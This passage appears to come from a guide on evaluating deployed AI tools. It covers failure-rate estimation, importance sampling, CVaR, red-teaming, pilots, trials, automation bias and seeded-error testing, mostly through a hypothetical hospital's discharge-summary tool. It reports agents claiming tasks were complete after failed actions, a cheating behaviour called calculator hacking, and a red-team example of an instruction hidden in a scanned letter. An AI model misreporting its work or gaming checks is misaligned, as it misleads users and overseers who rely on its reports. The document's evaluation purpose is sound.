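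But many wrong answers come with high confidence. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models from six laboratories gave 72% of their wrong answers a confidence of at least 80 out of 100, and only 9% a confidence below 50. None of the models abstained, though the test did not reward them for doing so. Right answers may have had even higher confidence, so the 72% alone does not show that the confidence scores were useless.

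A more accurate model is not necessarily better at judging its own answers. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions, and the most accurate was not the best calibrated. Two models had better Brier scores than the human tester, but newer models did not always improve on older ones. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models were better calibrated, meaning that they estimated their overall success rate more accurately. Discrimination, the ability to identify which tasks they would fail, improved on τ-bench but mostly worsened on GAIA.

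Agents can also report success after failing. Li, Ko and colleagues examined almost 80,000 failed runs by 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent had changed a record and then ended the conversation as if the work were complete. In one case, an employee asked for more access to a company program. The software returned an error, but the agent told the employee that it had updated the access.

Developers can train models to abstain more selectively. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training that reduced confident errors while keeping accuracy roughly the same on questions the model was known to be able to answer. It reports the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, because a single score may not show whether a model guesses too often or rarely answers. Buyers should ask suppliers for all three figures.

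They also need to test the model's confidence on their own cases, which is difficult when serious errors are rare. The hospital group found only three severe errors in 3,000 drafts. Even if the tool had given low confidence to all three, the true share of severe errors it flags could be as low as 37%.

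## Estimating rare and severe failures

The hypothetical hospital group's test of 3,000 drafts would probably miss an error that occurs once in 100,000 drafts, even one that could kill a patient. At least one such error can still become likely once clinicians use the tool every day.

### How exposure makes rare failures likely

If each use fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *n* uses is

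1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ 1 − e^(−*np*)

If a failure has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring on each use, the expected number of failures in a million uses is one. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63%, and the chance of two or more is about 26%.

The hospital group issues 100,000 summaries a year, so it would have about a 10% chance of such a failure in any one year. A supplier with 100 customers of that size should expect ten such failures a year. The absence of failures at one hospital group is therefore weak evidence that the model never fails this way.

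The formula assumes that failures are independent, but one software fault can affect many patients at once. Suppose every failure comes from a fault that causes 100 failures together, such as an update that makes the tool misread one laboratory's units. If the average failure rate is still one in a million, the chance of any failure in a million uses falls to about 1%, but a year with such a fault would have 100 failures.

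### Why direct sampling becomes too costly

To estimate a failure rate *p* with a standard error of 10% of *p*, testers need about 100/*p* runs. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about ten million runs. The hospital group tolerates a rate of 1 in 10,000, so it would need about a million drafts, far more than its clinicians could read.

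Small tests often find no failures, which leaves the failure rate unknown. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) studied a small model that sometimes wrote an insecure line of code, before and after training meant to prevent this. Tests of 2,000 runs on each version typically found no failures. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with any failure rate up to about 0.15% at 95% confidence, so the tests could not show whether the training had helped. It took a few hundred thousand runs to show that it had.

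### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by testing a version of the system that fails more often and then correcting for the difference. It has four steps:

1. Testers generate outputs from the failure-prone version.
2. They grade each output as a failure or not.
3. For each failure, they divide the probability that the real system would write that exact text by the probability that the failure-prone version would. The result is the failure's weight.
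4. They add up the weights and divide by the number of outputs.

As a formula,

estimated failure rate = (1/*k*) × Σ *h*(*xᵢ*) × *p*(*xᵢ*) / *q*(*xᵢ*)

where *k* is the number of outputs and *h* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The real system writes text *xᵢ* with probability *p*, and the failure-prone version writes it with probability *q*. Testers can calculate both by multiplying the probabilities of the text's tokens.

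Suppose that, for one patient's record, the hospital group's tool can make only two severe errors. The group generates 1,000 drafts from a failure-prone version:

| Draft | Probability in the real tool | Probability in the failure-prone version | Weight | Drafts found | Sum of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 0.00002 | 0.20 | 0.0001 | 200 | 0.02 |
| Wrong medicine | 0.00008 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 10 | 0.08 |
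| No severe error | 0.9999 | 0.79 | Not counted | 790 | 0 |

The estimate is (0.02 + 0.08) / 1,000 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000, which is correct. If the group had generated 1,000 drafts from the real tool instead, it would have had about a 90% chance of finding no severe errors.

The method can also be badly wrong without any warning. Suppose the failure-prone version wrote the wrong medicine in only one draft in 10,000. About nine times in ten, the 1,000 drafts would include no such error, and the estimate would be about 0.00002, a fifth of the true rate. If one such error did appear, its weight of 0.8 would raise the estimate to about eight times the true rate. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that testers can miss an important failure even when the ones they find have consistent weights.

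### How well importance sampling has worked

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested 313 harmful requests, collecting 10,000 answers per request from each of five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely token, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. Over 10,000 random samples per request, 74% produced at least one. For Olmo-3-7B, the least affected model, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

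Errors by the LLM judge that graded the answers may account for part of this rise. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for about 63% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful answer. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge wrongly flagged harmless answers less often than this, at least for that model.

Importance sampling came close to the 10,000-sample estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The team also tested two of the models on invented facts and on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), with 20 leading questions for each. The method was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest for the rarest behaviour. The comparison cannot confirm rates much below 1 in 10,000, because 10,000 direct samples would usually contain no such failures.

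Yang and colleagues tested their estimation method on rarer events, down to one in a billion, in two small models. Most of the events were the appearance of a particular token, whose true probability they could calculate independently. For events rarer than one in ten million, the method needed on average over 800 times less computation than direct sampling. With 128 samples, 95% of the estimates typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth. That may be accurate enough to show that a failure is negligible, but not to distinguish a rate of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 50,000.

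Reichherzer and colleagues combined importance sampling with extrapolation. They measured a failure where it was common, worked out how quickly its rate fell as the model became more like the real one, and extended that trend. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of directly measured rates, some as low as about one in 100,000. Reweighting was more accurate when a failure took only one form, but extrapolation avoided large misses when a failure took several forms, as clinical errors usually do.

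All three methods require the model's token probabilities, which a hospital that buys a finished tool will rarely have. The hospital could ask the supplier to run the tests.

A hospital can more easily apply importance sampling to its inputs, as Pinterest does when it oversamples risky content and reweights the results. Kim and colleagues applied the method to school arithmetic problems, varying the names and numbers in each. Failures clustered on a few inputs. In one problem, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, set to low reasoning effort, involved the fraction 2/7. By sampling such inputs more often, the team needed up to 156 times fewer runs than with uniform sampling. It also found that the failure rates of models with over 99.9% accuracy could differ by a factor of 2.4.

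### Forecasting from the worst inputs in a test

Some inputs a system receives in use will be worse than any in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates how much worse using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict the height of a once-in-a-century flood.

To estimate how often rare failures occur, evaluators can first estimate the probability *p* that the model fails on each test input. They then convert the ten highest probabilities to scores, −log(−log *p*), fit a straight line relating the scores to the logarithm of how rare such inputs are, and extend the line to rarer inputs.

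Suppose the worst input in 100 fails 0.1% of the time and the worst in 1,000 fails 1% of the time. The value of −log *p* has dropped by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61. The forecast assumes that it drops by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of inputs:

| Number of inputs | −log *p* for the worst input | Failure probability of the worst input |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
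| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 3.07 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.05 | 13% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using older Anthropic models. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. In most of these tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes less computation than measuring the probability of any harmful answer.

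For the hospital group, a factor of ten is the difference between ten severe errors a year and 100. The forecasts also assume that future inputs will resemble the test inputs, so a new ward with a different record template could immediately invalidate the group's forecast. The team checked the forecasts only for deployments up to about 1,000 times larger than the test.

### Adaptive sampling, level by level

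Another approach divides one rare event into several common ones. If a tenth of answers reach a first level of severity, a tenth of those reach a second, and a tenth of those reach a third, the probability of reaching the third level is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. Testers choose each level using the results so far.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied this to models that outsiders can reach only through an interface. They estimated how often a model wastes computing time by writing at least 20,000 tokens in reply to a prompt assembled at random from word fragments.

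They sent 1,000 prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The longest tenth of the answers had at least 878 tokens. The team took the 100 prompts behind them and made small random changes, keeping a changed prompt only if its answer was still that long, until it had 1,000 again. The longest tenth of the new answers had at least 1,719 tokens, and the longest tenth of the next set had at least 8,118. In the final set, about 33.5% reached 20,000, so the estimate was

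0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335, or about 1 in 3,000.

This took 3,700 model runs. At that rate, direct sampling with the same number of runs would have found about one such answer. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3%.

In four comparisons, the average estimate agreed with direct sampling, and Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities those comparisons covered. They also say their figures do not show how often ordinary users would see such answers.

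The method needs a score that shows how close an output is to failure. A wrong dose can be scored this way, since testers can look first for doses that are 10% too high, then 50% too high, then ten times the correct dose. A missing allergy is harder to score because a draft either mentions the allergy or does not.

Estimators can also be biased. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested several on very small models, for events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Some methods often returned zero because they found no failures, while another tended to overestimate. The best method depended on how serious each kind of error would be. A hospital might accept an estimator that tends to overestimate, because an underestimate could lead it to approve a dangerous tool.

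### Guaranteed bounds

An estimate from any of these methods can be too low by chance. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) instead calculate a guaranteed minimum for the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a single prompt. They search for distinct harmful answers and add up the model's probabilities of writing each one. If a model would write three such answers with probabilities of 0.0002, 0.0001 and 0.00005, its probability of giving a harmful answer is at least 0.00035.

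For one dangerous request to Llama 3.2 3B, the lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer was about four in ten million. Direct sampling with the same amount of computation found no harmful answers, and its 95% confidence interval ran from zero to 5.2%. The lower bound and the top of that interval differ by a factor of more than 100,000, so the true probability remains very uncertain. The experiment counted an answer as harmful if it contained one of three phrases, so the lower bound applies to those phrases and not to harm in general.

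Testers can use a lower bound on the failure rate to show that a system is too dangerous, but to show that it is safe enough they need an upper bound, which still requires direct sampling or extra assumptions.

| Method | What testers need | What it guarantees | How researchers checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling over outputs (Angell and colleagues) | Token probabilities and a failure-prone version | Correct on average if that version can produce every failure | Comparison with 10,000 direct samples per request |
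| Importance sampling over inputs (Kim and colleagues) | A list of possible inputs and how common each is | Correct on average if every failing input has a chance of selection | Comparison with uniform sampling on arithmetic problems |
| Extrapolation and reweighting (Reichherzer and colleagues) | Token probabilities from two versions of the model | No guarantee for the extrapolation | Comparison with 41 directly measured rates |
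| Extreme value forecasts (Jones and colleagues) | A failure probability for each test input | None | Comparison with up to 90,000 further requests |
| Level-by-level sampling (Eshra and colleagues) | Access through an interface and a graded score | None for a single run | Four comparisons with direct sampling |
| Lower bounds (Nazeri and colleagues) | Token probabilities | The true probability is no lower, given the grader | Mathematical argument and tests on three small models |

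### Measuring the size of the worst losses

A failure rate does not measure how severe the failures are. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean loss across the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. Banks use it for trading losses and often call it expected shortfall.

Suppose a bank tests two chatbots on 1,000 questions each and estimates what each answer would cost:

| Loss from the answer | Answers by chatbot A | Answers by chatbot B |
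|---|---|---|
| €0 | 900 | 990 |
| €20 | 100 | 0 |
| €100 | 0 | 8 |
| €600 | 0 | 2 |
| **Mean loss over all answers** | **€2** | **€2** |
| **Mean loss in the worst 5% (50 answers)** | **€20** | **€40** |
| **Mean loss in the worst 1% (10 answers)** | **€20** | **€200** |

For chatbot B, the worst ten answers cost 8 × €100 + 2 × €600 = €2,000, or €200 on average. The two chatbots have the same mean loss, but B's worst 1% of answers cost ten times as much as A's. The gap is only twofold for the worst 5%, so a supplier could make a product look better by choosing which share of the worst answers to report after seeing the results.

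*READY or Not* (2026), on qualifying AI agents for use in companies, sets out a procedure that prevents this. The company fixes the loss scale, the share of cases, the tolerance and the confidence level before the final test. It approves the system only if the upper confidence limit on CVaR is within the tolerance. If the company assumes in its calculation that staff will catch a certain share of errors, it has to state that the result depends on that assumption.

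The estimate is unreliable when few cases fall in the tail. If chatbot B's true rate of €600 losses is two in 1,000, a test of 1,000 answers has about a 14% chance of containing no €600 losses. The other losses in the table would then give a CVaR of only €80 for the worst 1%.

*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) calculated CVaR for 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three LLM judges scored the answers for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliability. The abstract reports that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in their worst cases, but the main results give little support for this. Ranking the models by CVaR, the mean over the worst 5% of answers, instead of by the overall mean swaps only one pair, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose CVaR scores differ by about 8%. The paper does not present its scores as real-world rates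 of harm.

Losses may also change as customers or markets change. In *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) prove that their method keeps CVaR close to a chosen limit in the long run, even if the inputs drift. They tested it on investment portfolios and on toxic output from language models. The guarantee is for the long run, so losses could exceed the limit early on.

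CVaR is better suited to a bank that can put a price on each error than to a hospital, which sets a separate tolerance for each grade of severity.

### What every estimate depends on

An estimated failure rate applies only to the inputs that testers assumed. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without changing their meaning, the probability of a harmful answer often shifted by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about five in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. Eshra and colleagues found that changing how they generated prompts could alter an estimate a hundredfold.

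Testing on real past inputs reduces this problem. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations, cut each off after a user's message and had a new OpenAI model write the next answer. They used these answers to forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then compared the forecasts with the rates after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking, which was forecast at 1.7 cases per 100,000 but occurred at a rate of 35.2. This seems to have happened mainly because the test did not reproduce the conditions of real use closely enough. By the team's main measure, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, but they were more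 accurate for behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

The team set its threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003%, or three cases per 100,000. Even a developer with a vast number of real conversations may therefore miss new problems that are rarer than its detection threshold.

Grading mistakes can also add more to the estimate of a rare rate than real failures do. In the importance sampling example above, the 790 good drafts have an average weight of about 0.9999 / 0.79 = 1.27. If a judge wrongly marked one of them as a severe error, that draft would add about 0.0013 to the estimate, raising it from 1 in 10,000 to almost 14 in 10,000. Clinicians should therefore check every failure a judge reports, starting with those with the largest weights, and a sample of the drafts it passed.

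Testers also have to define a failure before they can estimate its rate. An estimate for wrong doses, for example, would not count drafts that list another patient's medicines. Williams and colleagues therefore also ran an open-ended search for new misbehaviour. They found that it would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show the behaviour.

Most of the evidence for these methods concerns harmful requests to small models. Other studies cover problems such as arithmetic mistakes, insecure code and overlong answers, but none of them estimated the rate of a rare clinical or financial error. A discharge summary is also longer and harder to grade than an arithmetic answer. The hospital group could use these methods to find risky kinds of record, but should not rely on them alone to claim that severe errors occur less than once in 10,000 summaries.

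### Expert red-teaming

In red-teaming, people deliberately try to make a system fail. Pharmacists might write records in which two medicines have similar names, or a dose changes three times during one hospital stay. A security specialist might hide an instruction to the model in a scanned referral letter. These experts can find failures that nobody had listed and show how severe they could become.

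Their success rate is not a failure rate in normal use, because they choose difficult cases and keep trying until something breaks. Suppose the pharmacists write 200 difficult records and the tool makes a severe error on 40 of them, or 20%. If one real record in 5,000 is of this kind and the tool fails on those equally often, the rate from such records is

0.20 × 1/5,000 = 0.00004, or four errors in 100,000 summaries.

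If only one real record in 500,000 is of this kind, the same red-team result implies one error in 25 years. Neither figure includes errors on other kinds of record.

Results on hard cases may not even show whether a problem is getting better or worse. Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts from ordinary conversations with results on OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. For types of disallowed content whose rates changed by at least half, results on the hard prompts predicted the direction of change correctly 54% of the time, little better than chance, while the forecasts were right 92% of the time.

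A red team that finds nothing also gives limited reassurance. Jones and colleagues point out that a targeted search can miss a failure if it is aimed at the wrong place, and can also find failures too rare to occur in practice. Red-team results matter more for a public chatbot, because attackers will search for weaknesses the same way and share what works. For the discharge tool, the hospital group should take each failure the experts find, count how many of last year's records have the same features, and test the tool on a random sample of those records.

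## Testing in the workplace and measuring human review

The hypothetical hospital group has so far tested only uncorrected drafts, but its tolerance applies to signed summaries. It also needs to know the catch rate, the share of the tool's errors that clinicians correct before those errors do harm. The group can measure this while introducing the tool in four stages: a replay of past cases, shadow deployment, a limited pilot and a controlled trial. The FDA's five forms of clinical confirmation follow a similar order.

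### Replaying past cases

The hospital group's test on 3,000 past records was a replay. A replay can reveal problems that a supplier's benchmark would miss, such as trouble with the hospital's own templates and abbreviations. Most of the work is clinicians grading the outputs. An organisation should skip the replay only if it has no past cases, as with a new service.

A replay is also a cheap way to choose between designs. Before a pilot at Stanford, Grolleau and colleagues compared their summarisation workflow, MedAgentBrief, with a single prompt. With every model they tried, the workflow's summaries contained more of the key facts but cost more to produce.

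Replays show little about what happens when staff work with the drafts. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* compared summaries written by physicians and by a model for 100 past hospital stays. The model's summaries were of similar quality but contained more errors, most of which had little potential for harm. The study suggests that hospitals could use them after human review, but it did not test that review. Reviewing may also take longer than expected. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary details in AI-drafted replies can give doctors more editing to do.

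The results can also be too favourable if testers give the tool the complete record. Staff often add notes and laboratory results after a patient has left, and the tool would not have had these when it wrote the draft. Testers should therefore give the tool only what the record contained when the draft would have been written.

### Shadow deployment

In shadow deployment, the model writes drafts from live records, but staff do not use the drafts. Testers can see what happens when the laboratory feed is late, a patient has two records or a server fails at the weekend. The hospital group would collect 3,000 drafts in about 11 days, but a run of several weeks would also cover holidays and the arrival of new junior doctors.

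Engineers have to connect the tool to the hospital's systems and protect the data, and clinicians have to grade drafts that nobody will use. The group also needs a rule for when a draft reveals a danger. For example, if a grader sees that a draft lists an allergy missing from the clinician's summary, somebody has to tell the ward.

A buyer can reasonably skip this stage if the tool has no live data feed, for example because staff paste in the text themselves.

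### A limited pilot with stopping rules

In a pilot, a small group of staff use the outputs in their work. This is the first stage that shows how much of a draft they keep, what they correct and how long it takes. It is also the first that exposes patients or customers to the system's errors.

Stanford ran its pilot on one medical unit from August to October 2025. MedAgentBrief, running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, drafted summaries every night and emailed them to the physicians, who used some of the text for 219 of 384 discharges. In feedback on 100 summaries, the physicians reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2% (Stanford, 2026). They rated one unedited summary as likely to cause moderate harm. It described a patient's switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics but omitted that the treatment was already complete and that the tablets were a precaution for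 an unrelated condition. Independent reviewers later judged that this summary posed no risk.

The physicians seem to have benefited. Their average burnout score fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4. They thought the tool saved them more than ten minutes per summary, but the median time fell only from 10.7 to 7.8 minutes, a difference that could be due to chance. The pilot had no comparison group, so something else, such as a quieter period on the unit, may have lowered the burnout score.

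The safety results are weaker evidence than they appear. Physicians commented on 40% of the summaries they had used but only 7% of those they had not. If they rejected the worst summaries, the feedback made the tool look safer than it was. Also, by the rule of three, finding no severe harm in 100 summaries is compatible with a severe-harm rate of up to about 3%, which would mean 3,000 such summaries a year in the hospital group.

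Coverage was also low in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, where 31 physicians used an AI tool to help write 7,545 notes in two months but evaluated only 356 of them (4.7%). Pilot organisers should pick the outputs for grading at random and give staff time to grade them.

Organizations running a pilot should also decide beforehand what would make them pause it. One severe error that reaches a patient can be enough reason to pause and investigate. More common errors need a threshold. Suppose a benefits agency accepts minor errors in 5% of its letters, checks 100 random letters each week and pauses the pilot if ten or more contain one. An acceptable system with a true error rate of 5% would reach that threshold in about 3% of weeks, but the chance of at least one false alarm over 12 weeks would be about 29%. Raising the threshold to 12 letters cuts that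 chance to about 5%, and a system with a true rate of 15% would still have about an 84% chance of reaching it in any one week.

Financial firms in the United Kingdom can run pilots with help from their regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Its AI Live Testing scheme began working with its first group of firms in October 2025. In April 2026, the FCA announced a second group of eight, including Barclays, UBS and the credit-reference company Experian (FCA, 2026). They are testing uses such as investment support, agents that make payments and the detection of money laundering. The FCA and Advai, a company that specialises in testing AI, help them with risk management and live monitoring. Retail Banker International (2026) reports that the tests take place in a controlled setting with real customers.

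The scheme has not yet produced public evidence on error rates. The FCA committed to publishing an evaluation (FCA, 2025), which it now expects in the first quarter of 2027. The evaluation will be most useful to other buyers if it gives the number of cases tested and the failures at each grade of severity.

An organisation can skip a separate pilot if it starts a controlled trial on a small scale, with the same stopping rules.

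### A controlled trial

A pilot needs a comparison group to show whether the tool caused a change. A randomized controlled trial can show this because random assignment should spread other influences about equally between staff with and without the tool. According to *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* in Becker's Hospital Review, NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, plans a trial of this kind for its summary tool to assess the quality of notes and the time clinicians spend on them.

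The Kenyan trial that found no significant effect on treatment failure shows how much such a study requires. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* covers 9,691 patients treated by 103 clinical officers (health workers with three years of training) between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 52 of the clinicians to work with a tool based on GPT-4o, which commented automatically as they wrote their notes. They randomised clinicians rather than patients because a clinician could not realistically switch between working with and without the tool.

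Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits found that clinicians with the tool recorded better diagnoses and treatment plans, but their patients' treatment failed about as often as that of patients in the other group. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, a difference that chance could explain. The adjustment may have reversed the direction of the result because patients within clinics were unevenly divided between the groups. One clinic had 329 patients in the group with the tool and 24 in the other.

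The trial was far too small to measure rare harm. Fourteen patients in the group with the tool died or went to hospital, compared with 17 in the other group. Simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference in these events would take more than 100,000 patients, about as many as the hospital group discharges in a year. The researchers warn against treating the similar numbers as evidence that the two kinds of care are equally safe.

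The clinicians also left much of the good advice unused. Experts examined 1,000 cases in which the tool had issued its most serious alert and rated 91.8% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The experts judged the clinician's decision whether to follow the advice unjustified in 71.6% of cases. The trial offered no incentives to use the tool, which may partly explain why its results were weaker than those of *AI-based Clinical Decision Support*, an earlier study in the same network of clinics. That study also measured clinicians' errors, which a tool can reduce more easily than it can improve patients' health.

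A trial takes months of recruitment and follow-up, and staff in the comparison group have to work without the tool. If the hospital group only wants to know the error rate in signed summaries, it could skip the trial and grade a sample from the pilot. It would need a trial to check a supplier's claim that the tool improves patients' health.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. A trial registration listed by Veeva gives several possible causes, including fatigue during long shifts, overconfidence in technology and diffusion of responsibility, in which nobody feels fully responsible for the result.

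Professionals can miss most of a model's errors. In a simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Each faulty draft was missed by at least 13 of them, and only one physician corrected all four. Still, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

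Physicians trained in AI can still be misled by a model's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in mid-2025, in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received advice without errors, while the other received some advice with serious mistakes planted by the researchers. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the physicians consulted the model, and that those exposed to the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

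Time pressure may make the errors harder to catch. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) had ten junior doctors at NYU Langone edit two summaries of each of 100 hospital stays, one written by a model and one by the patient's clinicians. The doctors had ten minutes to read the record and three minutes to edit each summary, and did not know who or what had written it. Senior physicians then compared the edited versions. They judged the clinicians' version freer of invented or wrong statements in 26% of comparisons and the model's in 9.5%, and saw no difference in the rest.

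Most of these differences were slight, and the edited model versions were more complete. The tool used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have replaced, and it summarised summaries, a method that often put events in the wrong order. Subramanian and Rosner (2025), in *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, add that the junior doctors did not know the patients, which may have made subtle errors harder to spot. A doctor who had treated the patient might spot more of them. The study did not count the errors before editing, so it gives no catch rate.

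*For the record*, a review of voice tools for clinical notes, cites a more encouraging study, in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech-recognition errors may be easier to notice than a language model's, since a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence. The paper warns that omissions may still be hard to spot.

Better software can also help reviewers. After the NYU study, the hospital and the supplier added links from each fact in a draft to the note it came from. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested warnings in a randomised trial of 72 physicians, who assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained planted errors in three cases. One group also saw a reminder of the model's accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic light for each case,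 based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than physicians who saw only the advice, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial does not show whether the reminder or the traffic light helped, and a wrong green light could make reviewers less careful.

### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

An organisation whose reviewers catch a third of errors would make very different decisions from one whose reviewers catch almost nine tenths, so each organisation has to measure its own catch rate. In seeded-error testing, testers plant known errors in some drafts, mix these with unaltered ones and give them all to the people who will review drafts at work. The testers then count how many planted errors are gone from the signed versions.

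The hospital group plants 200 severe errors, and its clinicians catch 160. The catch rate is

160 ÷ 200 = 80%,

with a 95% interval of about 74% to 85%. If 20 clinicians each reviewed ten of the errors, a correlation of 0.1 between one clinician's results would widen the interval to roughly 71% to 87%.

The errors that get past review determine the harm:

error rate after review = error rate in drafts × (1 − catch rate)

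Suppose a bank's chatbot makes 50 serious errors in every 10,000 letters it drafts. If staff catch 90% of the errors, five reach customers. If they catch 80%, the number doubles to ten.

The planted errors also have to resemble the real ones. If clinicians caught 95% of wrong doses but only 65% of omissions, a test with equal numbers of each would show a catch rate of 80%. If three quarters of the tool's real errors were omissions, the true rate would be 72.5%. Testers should copy errors that the tool made in the replay, in the same proportions, and report a separate catch rate for each failure mode. They should also check reviewers' edits to the unaltered drafts, because a hurried reviewer can turn a correct statement into a wrong one.

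The method's main weakness is that reviewers may be more alert during a test. If the group spread its 200 planted errors over 2,000 drafts, one draft in ten would contain an error. In the replay, severe errors appeared in only one draft in 1,000, so a clinician who signs 500 summaries a year would encounter one about every two years. People tend to overlook things they rarely find, so the catch rate at work may be below 80%.

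Testers can reduce this problem by planting errors during ordinary shifts without saying which drafts contain them. Airport security services do something similar when their software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. In a hospital, the software would have to restore the correct text before the summary was sent out, and a fault in that step could harm a patient. A safer check is to compare how often clinicians catch planted and real errors of moderate severity, which are common enough to count in a pilot. If clinicians caught 70% of the planted errors but only 50% of the real ones, the group would have reason to distrust its figure for severe errors too.

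A seeded-error test takes staff time. *For the record* reports that clinicians in a simulation needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. At that pace, 2,000 drafts would take 150 hours. Reviewers may become complacent as they get used to the tool, a risk that Subramanian and Rosner also raise, so the group should repeat a smaller test at intervals.

### Whether to rely on a human in the loop

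Organisations often use a "human in the loop", someone who checks or approves a system's outputs, as their main safeguard. Some financial officials doubt that this is enough. In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, Alexander (May 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested it matters more for firms to keep overall accountability for what their systems do.

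Human review is difficult partly because of the number of decisions. If an AI agent made 10,000 payments a day and a person took 30 seconds to check each one, the checks would take about 83 hours a day. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said relying on a person to approve every agent's action was "unlikely to be realistic", according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*. Participants at roundtables described by Bank of England (2026) similarly said AI agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop.

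Keeping a human reviewer also has benefits. Even a reviewer who catches only a third of the errors prevents some harm, and one who knows the patient or customer may notice a problem that no automatic check covers. A person can also stop a system that starts to misbehave. In Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026), Bhavi Mehta of the consultancy Bain & Co. warns that a bank without control over its AI can face significant regulatory exposure when outputs are wrong. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that one of the consortium's working groups listed human review among the features that can make generative AI more explainable and transparent.

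The officials' doubts are strongest for agents that act quickly and in large numbers, and weaker for the discharge tool, because a clinician already has to sign every summary. But the hospital group should treat that signature as evidence that a summary is correct only as far as its tests support. It could also give one senior clinician the authority to switch the tool off.

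## Using the supplier's evidence and handling model updates

Suppliers can often show a buyer the model developer's system card, an independent evaluator's report and a certificate. These documents can help the buyer draw up a shortlist, but they seldom cover the buyer's own use of the model. They and the buyer's own test results can also go out of date when the supplier changes the model.

### System cards, outside reports and certificates

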